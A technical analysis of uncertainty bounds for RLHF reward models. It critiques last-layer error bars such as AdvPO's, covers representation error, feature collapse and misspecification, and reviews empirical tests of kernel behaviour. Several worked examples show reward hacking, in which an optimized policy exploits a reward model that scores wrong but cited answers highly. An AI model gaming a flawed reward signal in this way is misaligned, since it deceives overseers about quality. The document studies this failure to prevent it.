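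The difference between the two widths can be large. In the length example, g is (ℓ, ℓ²), which earlier gave an error bar of about 54 at 1,000 words from 1,000 comparisons of short responses. If training stops at w = −0.05 instead of −0.1, refitting the head compensates so well on short responses that no score gap is wrong by more than about 0.013, which is too small for 1,000 comparisons to detect. But at 1,000 words, the model predicts a reward of about 4.7 when the true reward is zero. The error bar computed from the trained embedding ℓ − 0.05ℓ² is only 0.8 there, because it accounts for error in θ but not in w.

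Using the full gradient for a model with seven billion weights would require a matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Even for small networks on real datasets, Zhou and colleagues kept only the matrix's diagonal. They also replace the number of weights in the bound with an effective dimension, because so many features could otherwise make the bound useless. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions the kernel distinguishes among the available options.

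Zhou and colleagues say their analysis assumes only that the reward is bounded. They prove in their key lemma that some weight change makes the reward exactly linear in the network's gradients at initialization, for the finite list of options the learner will see in T rounds. A wide network has more weights than the list has entries, so if the gradients on the list are linearly independent, there is a weight change that fits any given set of rewards. They say explicitly that this weight change is not a ground truth and exists only for the analysis.

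A short list of options is natural in a bandit problem, but a policy that writes text has far too many possible responses to list. The required weight change may also grow with the list. Zhou and colleagues' bound depends on the size of that change, and it stays informative if the reward belongs to the kernel's class of functions and has a bounded norm. For RLHF, the argument therefore relies again on the assumption that the reward is linear in fixed features, with the gradient in place of the embedding. This assumption is weaker because the gradient includes the embedding as one block.

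Training the full network may also work better than training its linearization. Zhou and colleagues tested a variant of NeuralUCB that fits only the first-order expansion, and it did worse than the full algorithm. They conclude that a trained network predicts rewards better than a fixed feature map from the tangent kernel. Their networks had widths of only 20 and 100, so the result is weak evidence about language models. But it does show that part of a network's accuracy can come from changes in its features that the linear theory ignores.

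### Exploring with the last layer alone

Xu and colleagues propose a cheaper algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, which is the theoretical source for using the last layer in RLHF. It also chooses the option with the highest sum of predicted reward and width, but it computes the width from the last-layer embedding alone:

α·√(e′A⁻¹e), where A = λI + the sum of ee′ over the options chosen so far.

The algorithm refits the head by least squares after each reward and retrains the backbone less often (every 100 rounds in the experiments). On three classification datasets turned into bandit problems, it lost less reward than NeuralUCB. On one of them, it finished 15,000 rounds in 783 seconds, compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB. Xu and colleagues suggest that the diagonal approximation hurt NeuralUCB's performance, so the comparison does not show that using the full gradient gives worse uncertainty estimates.

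To justify leaving out the backbone's block, Xu and colleagues write the reward as

r*(x) = θ*′e(x;w) + θ₀′∇_w e(x;w₀)(w* − w₀),

where w holds the current backbone weights. It looks like the Taylor expansion above, but they construct w* differently. They take whatever θ*′e(x;w) leaves unexplained on the listed options and solve for the w* that makes the second term equal to it. In the terms used so far, the second term is the representation error ε, written as a gradient times a weight change. The equation holds for any θ*, however poor, so by itself it does not show that the last layer captures most of the reward.

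The resulting bound on the total reward lost over T rounds has two parts. One grows as √T, as for a linear bandit. The other comes from the network and is proportional to T/m^(1/6), where m is the network's width, so its contribution per round shrinks only if the network is wider. To keep this part small, Xu and colleagues assume that the embedding's gradient changes little from one option to another. The second term of the equation is then nearly the same for every option and hardly affects which one is best.

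Even with that assumption, the guarantee relies on feedback that offline RLHF lacks. If the algorithm overrates an option, it chooses that option, observes a lower reward than predicted and refits. Each choice also enters A, which shrinks the widths along directions the algorithm keeps choosing, and summing those widths gives the √T part of the bound. In offline RLHF, a policy can produce an overrated response thousands of times without a new label to correct the reward model.

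When Neural-LinUCB adds an option to A, it uses the embedding from before the reward arrived, so the noise in that reward cannot have influenced the features. A reward model's final embedding, by contrast, has been trained on every label in the dataset, so it can depend on the noise in those labels. Oh et al. adapt last-layer exploration to preferences, but their algorithm also gathers a new comparison in every round and uses embeddings computed beforehand.

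### The bound behind AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues carry the last-layer width over to offline RLHF. Their method, AdvPO, uses the same kind of pessimism as before, and Theorem 3.1 of their paper supplies the error bar. For an infinitely wide network with a positive definite tangent kernel (one in which the gradients at different inputs are linearly independent), they claim that with probability 1 − δ,

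|r*(x,y) − r(x,y)| ≤ b·√(e(x,y)′M_D⁻¹e(x,y)) + const.

The matrix M_D is λI plus the sum of ee′ over every response in the preference data, chosen or rejected. The radius b depends on the data and δ. In practice, b² is tuned over the values 1, 5, 10 and 15.

The proof has two steps:

1. Show that the fitted head is close to the best one, in the sense that √((θ* − θ)′M_D(θ* − θ)) ≤ b. Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is zero at the fitted head, then apply an earlier result for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.
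2. Write the true reward as θ*′e(x,y) + θ₀′∇_w e(x,y;w₀)(w* − w₀), following Xu and colleagues. Bound the second term by a constant, and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the difference between θ*′e and θ′e.

Both steps have gaps, and those in the first are easier to repair.

### Single embeddings and differences

Comparisons carry information about differences between embeddings, but M_D adds up the embeddings one at a time. For a pair of responses with embeddings e_c and e_r and difference z = e_c − e_r, Zhang and colleagues' condition for the fitted head sums (p_k − i_k)e_k over the two responses, where p_k is the predicted probability that response k wins, i_c is 1 and i_r is 0. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the sum equals (p_c − 1)z. It involves only the difference between the embeddings, as does every other quantity the proof derives from the loss. The result for generalized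 linear models therefore gives a bound in terms of the sum of zz′, which cannot validly be replaced with M_D.

A small example shows how badly the replacement can go wrong. Suppose each of 1,000 comparisons is between responses with embeddings (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The difference is always (0, 1), so the choices reveal nothing about the weight on axis 1. With λ = 1:

| Matrix | Entry for axis 1 | Entry for axis 2 | Unit width, axis 1 | Unit width, axis 2 |
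|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_D, from single embeddings | 2,001 | 501 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Matrix from differences | 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 0.032 |

Under M_D, axis 1 is the better-covered direction. But changing the weight on axis 1 does not change any predicted choice, so the head's error can be arbitrarily large while the quantity meant to bound it is zero. The inequality in the first step therefore fails.

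In general, ee′ summed over a pair equals ½zz′ + ½ss′, where s is the sum of the two embeddings. Including the ss′ term means counting what the two responses have in common as if people had judged it. Two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, a language and much of their content, so this term may be large.

The best reply is that AdvPO, like Zhu and colleagues' method, computes the width from the policy's average embedding minus a reference, which in AdvPO is the average embedding of answers such as the preferred ones in the data. If both averages are 1 on axis 1, the distance along that axis is zero and the mistaken entry has no effect. Along axis 2, M_D gives a somewhat wider error bar than the correct matrix, which is harmless. The two matrices may also be more alike across a whole dataset than in the example, because pairs from different prompts may differ in different directions.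 But this protection disappears once optimization moves the policy along axis 1, since M_D assigns that movement almost no penalty. A simple fix is to build the matrix from differences, as Zhu and colleagues and Oh and colleagues do.

The first step also treats the embedding as given, although it was trained on the labels that the bound uses. Developers could avoid this by training the backbone on half of the comparisons and fitting the head and the matrix on the other half, for which the embedding would be fixed in advance. The step also assumes that choice probabilities depend only on θ*′e, although the second step adds another term to the reward. Xu and colleagues' error bound for their head includes a correction for the resulting bias, but Zhang and colleagues' proof does not. Defining θ* as the head that best predicts choices on the distribution of comparisons removes much of the difficulty,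 because the remaining error then averages out in the loss, though only over responses like those in the comparisons.

### A constant that depends on the response

The second step replaces θ₀′∇_w e(x,y;w₀)(w* − w₀) with a constant. The weight change w* − w₀ is the same for every response, but the gradient depends on x and y. In the length example, with the embedding at its starting value, the leftover term is −0.1ℓ², which has magnitude 0.1 at 100 words and 10 at 1,000 words. If no response exceeds 1,000 words, the inequality holds with a constant of 10, but that is large compared with the true reward, which never exceeds 2.5. Without the constant, the error bar hardly changes as the policy's answers get longer and the leftover term grows.

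The two papers also define w* differently. Zhang and colleagues call it the unknown ground truth for the backbone, while Xu and colleagues construct it to fill a gap. If w* is the ground truth, the formula counts the backbone's movement twice, because the trained embedding already includes it. Suppose training finds the exact values, θ = 1 and w = −0.1. The trained embedding is then ℓ − 0.1ℓ², and the leftover term adds another −0.1ℓ². For a 500-word response, the formula gives 0, but the true reward is 2.5. Xu and colleagues' construction avoids the double counting, but it makes the leftover term whatever the last layer fails to express, and calling that a constant assumes the conclusion.

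Infinite width does not make the term constant. In Xu and colleagues' bounds, the gradient grows as √m and the weight change shrinks as 1/√m, so their product stays about the same size as the width m grows. Positive definiteness works against constancy because it makes the gradients at any finite list of responses linearly independent. This independence lets w* fit any rewards on the list, but it also lets the leftover term take any set of values there.

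Xu and colleagues rule out large variation by assuming that the gradient changes little between options, an assumption Zhang and colleagues do not state. But if the kernel is positive definite, with smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀, Xu and colleagues' proof implies that the score's gradients at any two listed options differ by at least √(λ₀m). The constant that limits how fast the gradient may change must then also grow as √m as the network widens. This growth cancels the 1/√m from the weight change, so the assumption cannot make the leftover term nearly uniform.

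The neural-tangent argument does contain a good reply. If the expansion is accurate and the true reward is linear in the full gradient g, the leftover term is also linear in g. A width computed from g would then treat the unknown w* like the unknown head, and the term would become ordinary estimation error that coverage can capture. In the length example, using g gives the error bar of 54 that the last layer misses.

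Such a width might also be practical to compute. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training low-rank additions to its weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. Malladi and colleagues show that when training behaves like a kernel method, LoRA of sufficient rank approximately preserves the tangent kernel, because it works like a random projection of the gradient. Projected gradients could therefore replace the full ones. However, AdvPO does not compute this width. Zhang and colleagues report experiments in which the last-layer width rises with the gap between proxy and gold reward, but their theorem does not explain why it should.

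### Starting the head at zero

The leftover term contains the starting head θ₀, so developers can eliminate it from the expansion by starting the head at zero. What remains is

r(x,y) ≈ θ′e(x,y;w₀),

a linear head on the pretrained embedding, which no preference label has influenced. To first order, this is the setting of Zhu and colleagues' theorem apart from the assumption about the true reward, and the last layer is then the whole gradient.

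The expansion achieves this by leaving out the backbone's training. When the head is zero, the score's derivative with respect to every backbone weight is also zero, so the first gradient step changes only the head. If the gradient stayed close to its starting value, as Malladi and colleagues' second condition requires, full fine-tuning would give much the same scores as training the head alone. Any appreciable difference between the two would have to come from terms that the expansion omits.

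The main such term is the product of the changes in the head and the backbone, which is now θ′∇_w e(x,y;w₀)(w − w₀). It is small early in training, because the backbone starts to move only after the head has, but it may not stay small. If the length example starts at θ₀ = 0 and w₀ = 0, the expansion contains only θℓ. Training can still reach θ = 1 and w = −0.1, which makes the product −0.1ℓ². This lowers the score from 1 to 0.9 at 100 words, but at 1,000 words the product is −10 and cancels the first-order term.

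Developers can keep the product smaller by training the head on the frozen backbone before fine-tuning both. Tomihari and Sato (2024) analyse this procedure for classification in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They find that training the head first gives it a much larger norm, which reduces how much the features change during fine-tuning. The same plausibly applies to reward models, because with a larger head, a smaller movement of the backbone produces the same change in score. The expansion would then be more accurate, and if the first stage used separate data, its features would still be independent of the comparisons used later. But θ₀ would no longer be zero, so the leftover term would return, and measuring its uncertainty would again require the backbone's part of the gradient.

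## The case that a learned embedding has errors coverage cannot see

Reward training strengthens the distinctions between responses that help predict the choices in the preference data. It does not train the backbone to keep distinctions that didn't affect those choices, even if people would care about them in responses the data never included. If the embedding loses such a distinction, two responses of very different quality can have the same embedding. They then get the same score and the same error bar, so feature coverage cannot reveal the problem.

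### A citation in place of a correct answer

Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if it cites a source and 0 otherwise. People care only about correctness, so the true reward is 2c. In the preference data, however, every correct answer cites a source and no wrong answer does, so f always equals c. Suppose the trained embedding stores only f. A head with weight 2 then gives the true reward of every response in the data. It correctly predicts that people will choose a correct answer over a wrong one 88 per cent of the time, so neither the training loss nor accuracy on held-out comparisons reveals that the embedding leaves out correctness.

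After 1,000 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in f, the width for a cited answer is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. Multiplying this by a radius of 2 gives an error bar of about 0.06. Suppose the policy writes an answer that cites a source but is wrong, so that f = 1 and c = 0. Its learned reward is 2, with a lower estimate of 1.94, but its true reward is 0. The whole error is representation error (ε = −2). With 100,000 comparisons of the same kind, the lower estimate rises to 1.99.

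If the embedding stored both f and c, the compared responses would always differ by (1, 1), so the data would determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. With λ = 1, the width for the wrong, cited answer would be 0.71, about 22 times as large as before, and more comparisons of this kind would hardly reduce it. The smallest weights that fit the data are about 1 and 1, which give the answer a score of 1 and a lower estimate of −0.41. A pessimistic policy would avoid it and write correct, cited answers, whose lower estimate is still 1.94. With either embedding, the data leave open whether people value citations or correctness, but the width reflects that uncertainty only if the embedding stores the two separately.

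How much harm follows depends on what the policy can write. Since the two kinds of cited answer have the same score, KL-regularized optimization multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose all the comparisons came from easy questions, and consider a hard question that the reference policy rarely answers correctly. With β = 0.25, optimization has this effect:

| Answer | Score | True reward | Reference policy | Optimized policy |
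|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cites a source | 2 | 2 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Wrong, cites a source | 2 | 0 | 1.0% | 88.2% |
| Wrong, no source | 0 | 0 | 98.9% | 2.9% |

The expected score rises from 0.02 to 1.94, while the expected true reward reaches only 0.18. If people also dislike misleading citations, so that a wrong, cited answer is worth −1, the expected true reward falls to about −0.7. The preference data would look the same in both cases.

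Training can cause this problem by shrinking c without erasing it. Suppose the embedding is (f, sc), where a small s shrinks the record of correctness. The width for the wrong, cited answer falls from 0.71 at s = 1 to 0.10 at s = 0.1 and 0.03 at s = 0.01. The true reward is still exactly linear in this embedding, with a weight of 2/s on the second coordinate, so ε is zero and the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues applies. But the guarantee requires a limit B on the size of the true weights, and at s = 0.1 B must be at least 20. The radius must then also be at least 20, which gives an error bar of 2.1, just enough to cover the error of about 2. A radius of 3.9, the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried for AdvPO, would give an error bar of 0.4, though their embeddings have a different scale, so the comparison is only illustrative. Developers can't determine the right B from the preference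 data, because the data contain no response in which c and f differ.

### Feature collapse

The same failure occurs in out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognizing inputs unlike the training data. Many methods train one network and treat an input as uncertain if its features lie far from those of the training inputs. In deep kernel learning, for example, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction) takes the network's features as input. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that an unconstrained network can map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features, which is called feature collapse, and that the Gaussian process is then confident about both. The paper also argues that the training objective, which combines a data-fitting term with a complexity penalty, directly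 encourages feature collapse.

The comparison with reward models is close because the uncertainty width has the same form as the standard deviation of a Gaussian process whose predictions are linear in the features. A reward model that stores only f cannot distinguish correct answers that cite a source from wrong answers that cite one.

Feature collapse is hard to detect from test accuracy. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a toy example in which two classes form interlocking crescents. One network assigned strongly correlated features to the two classes, which can make its uncertainty estimates unreliable, yet it classified as well as the comparison network. According to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), distance and density in feature space can serve as proxies for uncertainty only under important assumptions about that space. At the time, no method based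 on them matched deep ensembles, which train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. The paper suggests feature collapse as a possible reason.

A common remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires the distance between two inputs' features to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs. The lower multiple stops different inputs from collapsing together. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) finds that such constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The constraints improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks but made no significant difference on more complex ones. Another remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input from the features, still let some features collapse completely if they did not help separate the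 classes.

Transformers also have residual connections, which may offer some protection. But a bi-Lipschitz constraint preserves differences only in proportion to a chosen input distance. If that distance is based on the text, the embedding can place a correct calculation and a wrong one almost together, because they may differ by a single digit. This is the small-s case, where the embedding keeps the distinction but the width is still too narrow.

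Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and toy problems, and it does not show how often reward models collapse features. Some overoptimized responses may end up far from the training data, like the latent outliers that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports, where a distance measure could catch them. The sceptical case concerns responses that stay close to the training data.

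### Nearly linear rewards

Theory for misspecified linear models covers milder errors, in which the true reward is close to linear in the embedding but not exactly linear. Suppose for simplicity that people report rewards directly, with noise η_i on response i, and that developers fit the head by least squares with negligible λ. If M is the plain sum of e_ie_i′ over n training responses, the error that the fitted head adds at a new feature vector v is

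v′(θ̂ − θ*) = Σ a_iη_i + Σ a_iε_i, where a_i = v′M⁻¹e_i.

The number a_i measures how strongly training response i influences the prediction at v, and the squares of these numbers add up to v′M⁻¹v. Independent noise partly cancels in the first sum, which leaves the usual uncertainty width times a radius. The deviations in the second sum need not cancel. If none of them exceeds ε₀ in size, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the second sum to

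ε₀·√n·√(v′M⁻¹v).

Misspecification on the training data therefore adds ε₀√n to the radius. With ε₀ = 0.1 and the width of 0.03 from 1,000 observations, the extra error is at most 0.1. With 100,000 observations, the width is a tenth as large but the addition to the radius is ten times as large, so the bound is still 0.1. For pairwise choices, ε₀ bounds the difference between the two responses' deviations, and a similar argument multiplies the added term by at most 1/(4γ), which is about 2.4 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

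For a new response, the full error bound is

|r*(x,y) − r(x,y)| ≤ (R + ε₀√n)·√(v′M⁻¹v) + |ε(x,y)|,

where R is now the radius that matches the plain sum M. Only the final term involves the deviation of the new response itself, and neither M nor the labels limit it. In the citation example, ε₀ is zero because the head fits every training response exactly, and |ε| is 2 for the wrong, cited answer. Widening the error bar by the misfit on the training data would change nothing.

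Published bounds rule out this gap by assumption. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* assumes the deviation is at most ε for every available action, including those the learner has not tried. If the learner's observations cover the feature space well, the prediction error is at most 2ε√d, where d is the dimension of the embedding, plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. For a 4,096-dimensional embedding, 2√d is 128, so guaranteeing that the first term stays below 0.1 would require ε below 0.0008 on every response. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors may be much smaller.

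Detecting a poor embedding requires a similar assumption. *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* studies a learner that has several feature maps and must find out which make the reward linear. Its analysis assumes that no linear predictor on any misspecified map fits the rewards perfectly on average over the situations the learner meets, whatever actions it takes. The embedding f violates this assumption on the citation data, because a linear predictor on f fits those data perfectly.

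Even if some head is nearly right everywhere, ordinary fitting may choose a different one. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that least squares can amplify the error from misspecification by the density ratio, which measures how much more common an input is at test time than in training. Suppose one candidate function is wrong by 0.1 on every input, and another is right on 99 per cent of the training inputs but wrong by 0.9 on the rest. Their mean squared errors in training are 0.01 and 0.0081, so least squares chooses the second. If a policy then moves entirely to the 1 per cent of inputs where that function is wrong, its mean squared error grows a hundredfold, to 0.81.

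The paper gives a robust optimization algorithm that avoids this amplification, but its guarantee is still limited by the error of the best available function. With the embedding f, every head gives the same score to two cited answers worth 2 and 0, so every head is wrong by at least 1 on one of them.

Policy optimization makes rare errors matter more. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as decision-making under misspecification, in which the relevant error is the error on the response the optimizer selects. If one response in 1,000 is bad but outscores every ordinary response, only about 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain a bad response, so held-out accuracy hardly changes. But best-of-1,000 sampling selects a bad response 63 per cent of the time.

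### Coverage over a class of reward functions

A formal alternative is to measure coverage over every reward function the model could have learned, instead of over the heads on one embedding. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee of this kind for a method called FREEHAND. The method starts with a class of reward functions, such as all those that a given neural network can compute. It finds the function that best predicts the choices and keeps every function whose log-likelihood is nearly as high. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over this set. Reward is measured relative to a reference distribution of responses, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

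For a candidate function r, write

D_r(y,y′) = [r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′)] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)]

for its error on the reward difference between two responses. Zhan and colleagues' coefficient is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

(mean of D_r with y from the target policy and y′ from the reference) / √(mean of D_r² over the compared pairs),

or zero if that is negative. The coefficient is large if some candidate fits the comparisons well but badly underrates the target policy. If C is the coefficient, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss relative to the target is at most a constant times

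(C/γ)·√(log(N/δ)/n).

As before, γ is the smallest slope of the choice probability, and N measures the size of the class. For linear rewards, log N is roughly proportional to the number of features.

For a fixed embedding, this coefficient reduces to the feature coverage in the earlier linear bound. If m is the target's mean embedding minus the reference's, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences between compared embeddings, the ratio becomes

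m′(θ* − θ) / √((θ* − θ)′Σ(θ* − θ)).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this above by √(m′Σ⁻¹m), with equality when θ* − θ points along Σ⁻¹m. Zhan and colleagues use the inequality to recover Zhu and colleagues' result up to logarithmic factors.

If the embedding is also unknown, the coefficient is a maximum over more functions, so it stays the same or grows. Suppose 99 per cent of the comparisons differ by 1 in both citation (f) and correctness (c), and the other 1 per cent compare a correct answer with a wrong one when neither cites a source. The target policy writes correct answers without sources, and the reference distribution contains wrong answers without sources. If developers know that the embedding should be c, the coefficient is 1. If the class contains every weighted sum of f and c, a candidate that rewards citation instead of correctness is wrong on only 1 per cent of the comparisons,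 and the coefficient rises to 10. The developers would then need about 100 times as many comparisons, because the required number grows with the square of the coefficient. Without the 1 per cent of comparisons that separate correctness from citation, the coefficient would be infinite.

FREEHAND would still handle the original citation data well. Its set of plausible functions contains both 2f and 2c, so the worst-case reward of a wrong, cited answer is at most about zero. A correct, cited answer has a reward of about 2 under every function in the set, so the method favors it. The error bar computed from the embedding f cannot separate the two answers because training has already discarded 2c.

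A very flexible class needs much more data. If the class contains every possible function, the coefficient can reach the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. In the earlier example, a policy that makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely has a ratio of 2^100, so the coefficient could be about 10^15 and the required number of comparisons would scale with its square, 10^30. Zhan and colleagues prove that some dependence on this ratio is unavoidable in the worst case. They also show that covering each step separately is not enough, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that learning from stored preferences is strictly harder than standard offline reinforcement learning.

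Zhan and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the class contains the true reward. Later papers, including *Adversarial Policy Optimization* and Rashidinejad and Tian's *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), keep this assumption. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that their method competes with the best policy the data cover, measuring coverage with a coefficient like Zhan and colleagues'. They trace reward hacking to chance fluctuations in the labels for poorly covered responses, which can make bad responses look good or good ones look bad. Better coverage would remove such errors, but in the citation example the wrong answer already has very good coverage in the embedding.

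The assumption is at least weaker for a whole network than for one trained embedding, since other settings of the backbone's weights could store c. The main practical obstacle is searching over plausible functions, which Zhan and colleagues say is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty term. Training several reward models approximates the set of plausible functions more roughly, but it would not reveal the problem if every model learned to store f.

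### Fitting the embedding and the head on separate data

Developers can address part of the sceptic's complaint simply by splitting the data, as suggested earlier for AdvPO, and training the backbone on half of the comparisons and fitting the head on the other half. Without this split, noise in the labels can influence the features. Suppose 1,000 labels are coin flips and the backbone can select any one of 4,096 irrelevant, independent features. The best-looking feature will typically appear to have a weight almost four standard errors from zero, so an error bar that ignores the selection would wrongly indicate a real preference.

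With the split, the selected feature's weight would be close to zero on the fresh labels, and the error bar would have its intended meaning. But the backbone would be less well trained, and error bars would be about 40 per cent wider because the head would have half as many comparisons.

Learning the embedding and fitting its weight on separate data does not correct representation error. If all 1,000 citation comparisons come from the same source, c and f coincide in both halves. The first half can produce an embedding that stores only f, and a weight of 2 will still predict people's choices in the second half. The unit width becomes 0.045 instead of 0.03, and the wrong, cited answer still scores 2. To detect the error, developers need labels on responses in which c and f differ. If people compared correct and wrong answers that all cited sources, the reward model would predict an even split,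 but people would choose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time.

### When unlimited data are not enough

Collecting more comparisons from the initial model may not help either. Ackermann and colleagues call the reward model an inconsistent estimator after the first policy update, because even unlimited such comparisons would generally not produce the best reward model for the current policy's responses.

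In the length example, where length is the only feature, the best head gives it a weight of about 0.9 for responses of up to 100 words, about 0 for 400 to 600 words, and about −0.8 for 800 to 1,000 words. Even unlimited comparisons of short responses therefore lead to the wrong weight for a policy that has begun to write 500-word answers.

When Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model, they multiply each comparison's loss by the importance weight

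w = [π(y_c|x)·π(y_r|x)] / [π₁(y_c|x)·π₁(y_r|x)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the initial model that wrote the compared responses. If w never exceeds W, they prove that the excess loss on the current policy's distribution is at most

4W·(complexity of the reward class) + W·C_l·√((2/n)·log(2/δ)),

where C_l is the largest possible loss on one comparison. For common model classes, the complexity term also shrinks as data accumulate, so the corrected estimate converges to the lowest loss the model can achieve on the current policy's responses.

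The factor W can be very large. If the policy makes every token of two 100-token responses twice as likely, the pair's weight is 2^200. In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 and also use a blended ratio that limits large values. This correction is much milder than the one in the theorem. The exponent alone reduces 2^200 to 1.15, and it halves a comparison's weight only if the pair has become 2^1000 times less likely.

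The first test of the method uses full weights on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a wavy reward. The reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Under ordinary training, the policy's true reward rises at first and then falls. When the reward model is retrained on reweighted data, the policy comes close to the optimum in three rounds.

For language models, they use an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 278,496 pairs of responses and to judge the final policies. They compare ordinary reinforcement learning with two or three rounds of their method, which retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset.

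| Task and model | Ordinary RL | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 percentage points. The other rows use one seed each. When a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent over three rounds.

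Some of these gains come from changes other than the corrected reward model. In each round, the method also restarts the KL penalty from the latest policy and resets the value function, which predicts future reward. In a single-seed ablation on summarization, ordinary training reached 59.6 per cent and the full method reached 71.7 per cent after three rounds. Restarting the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds. Simply weakening the original KL penalty helped less than the full method.

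The experiments therefore support the full procedure more strongly than the claim that representation error causes overoptimization. The theoretical argument is sound whenever the reward model cannot represent the true reward, but it does not show how large the resulting error is. Reweighting also needs some relevant comparisons in the dataset. A finite dataset may include no wrong answers with citations, even though the initial model gives every possible response a positive probability. In that case, no set of weights can separate c from f.

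### The reply from rich embeddings

Defenders of fixed features can answer that a language model learns far more from pretraining than from preference data. Predicting text about many subjects requires hidden states that record many properties of the preceding text, perhaps including whether a claim fits known facts. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe the transformer's representation as a high-dimensional feature map for people's underlying preferences. If developers freeze the backbone, preference training cannot discard any of this information. The embedding may then contain both c and f. If so, the width would signal the problem that it misses when f is the only feature.

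The reply also applies to fine-tuned models, though less securely. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained embedding and may shrink c without removing it. Developers could partly correct for this by rescaling the embedding on unlabelled text that includes wrong answers with citations. In the example with embedding (f, sc), dividing the second coordinate by s restores the width of 0.71. Rescaling works only if the final hidden state still encodes correctness clearly enough to distinguish it from noise.

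ε does not have to be zero either. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) relates the tolerable deviation to Δ, the smallest reward gap between the best action and any other. A learner can succeed if the deviation is small enough compared with Δ/√d. The paper also proves a lower bound. Once the deviation reaches 3Δ·√(8·log k/(d − 1)) for k actions, linear features either are no better than learning about each action separately or leave the learner with losses that grow in proportion to time. With 4,096 features and 1,000 candidate responses, that threshold is about 0.35Δ. Smaller deviations may be harmless if good and bad responses differ enough in reward. But these results rely on bandit feedback, which offline RLHF lacks.

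A richer embedding also makes the guarantee more conservative. If it separates c from f, the policy cannot safely write a correct answer without a citation until someone compares such answers, because the data do not show which feature earns the reward. Defenders would accept this restriction, since the error bar then reflects what the comparisons leave undecided. But their reply depends on the empirical claim that a linear head can recover what people value from the pretrained embedding and remain accurate on responses unlike those compared.

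## How well linear heads hold up on frozen and fine-tuned embeddings

Two empirical claims would support treating the embedding as fixed. The first is that a linear head on pretrained features ranks responses about as well as a fully trained reward model. The second is that fine-tuning changes the network so little that the result can be described by a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at the start of fine-tuning. The most direct test of the first claim, on reward models with a frozen backbone, contradicts it except when preference comparisons are scarce. The main tests of the second claim use text classification instead of reward models, and their results are mixed.

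### Kernel behaviour on 14 classification tasks

Malladi and colleagues ran their experiments on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Their 14 tasks included judging the sentiment of a review, sorting questions by type and deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they drew five training sets with only 16 examples per label and five with 64. In most experiments they turned the task into a fill-in-the-blank problem, so the model needed no new head. For a film review, they appended "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

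The test had three conditions. A linear model on the gradient features had to reach at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. The first-order expansion, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, had to recover at least half of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. The average relative change in the tangent kernel's entries between the start and end of training had to be less than 2.

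The linear model consistently passed the first check on 12 of the 14 tasks and all three checks on eight. The table gives test accuracy for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and plain stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Linear model on gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Implication (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
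| Implication (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Question type (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Five tasks consistently showed no kernel behaviour: the last three in the table, a third implication task and one on the polarity of opinions. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to poor prompts. For example, the template for question types added only a colon, and the label word "Maybe" made some of the implication prompts ungrammatical. This explanation fits their theory, which requires the pretrained model to be close to solving the task already. It fits less well with the results on MNLI and SNLI, where the linear model fell well short even though the pretrained model did much better than chance.

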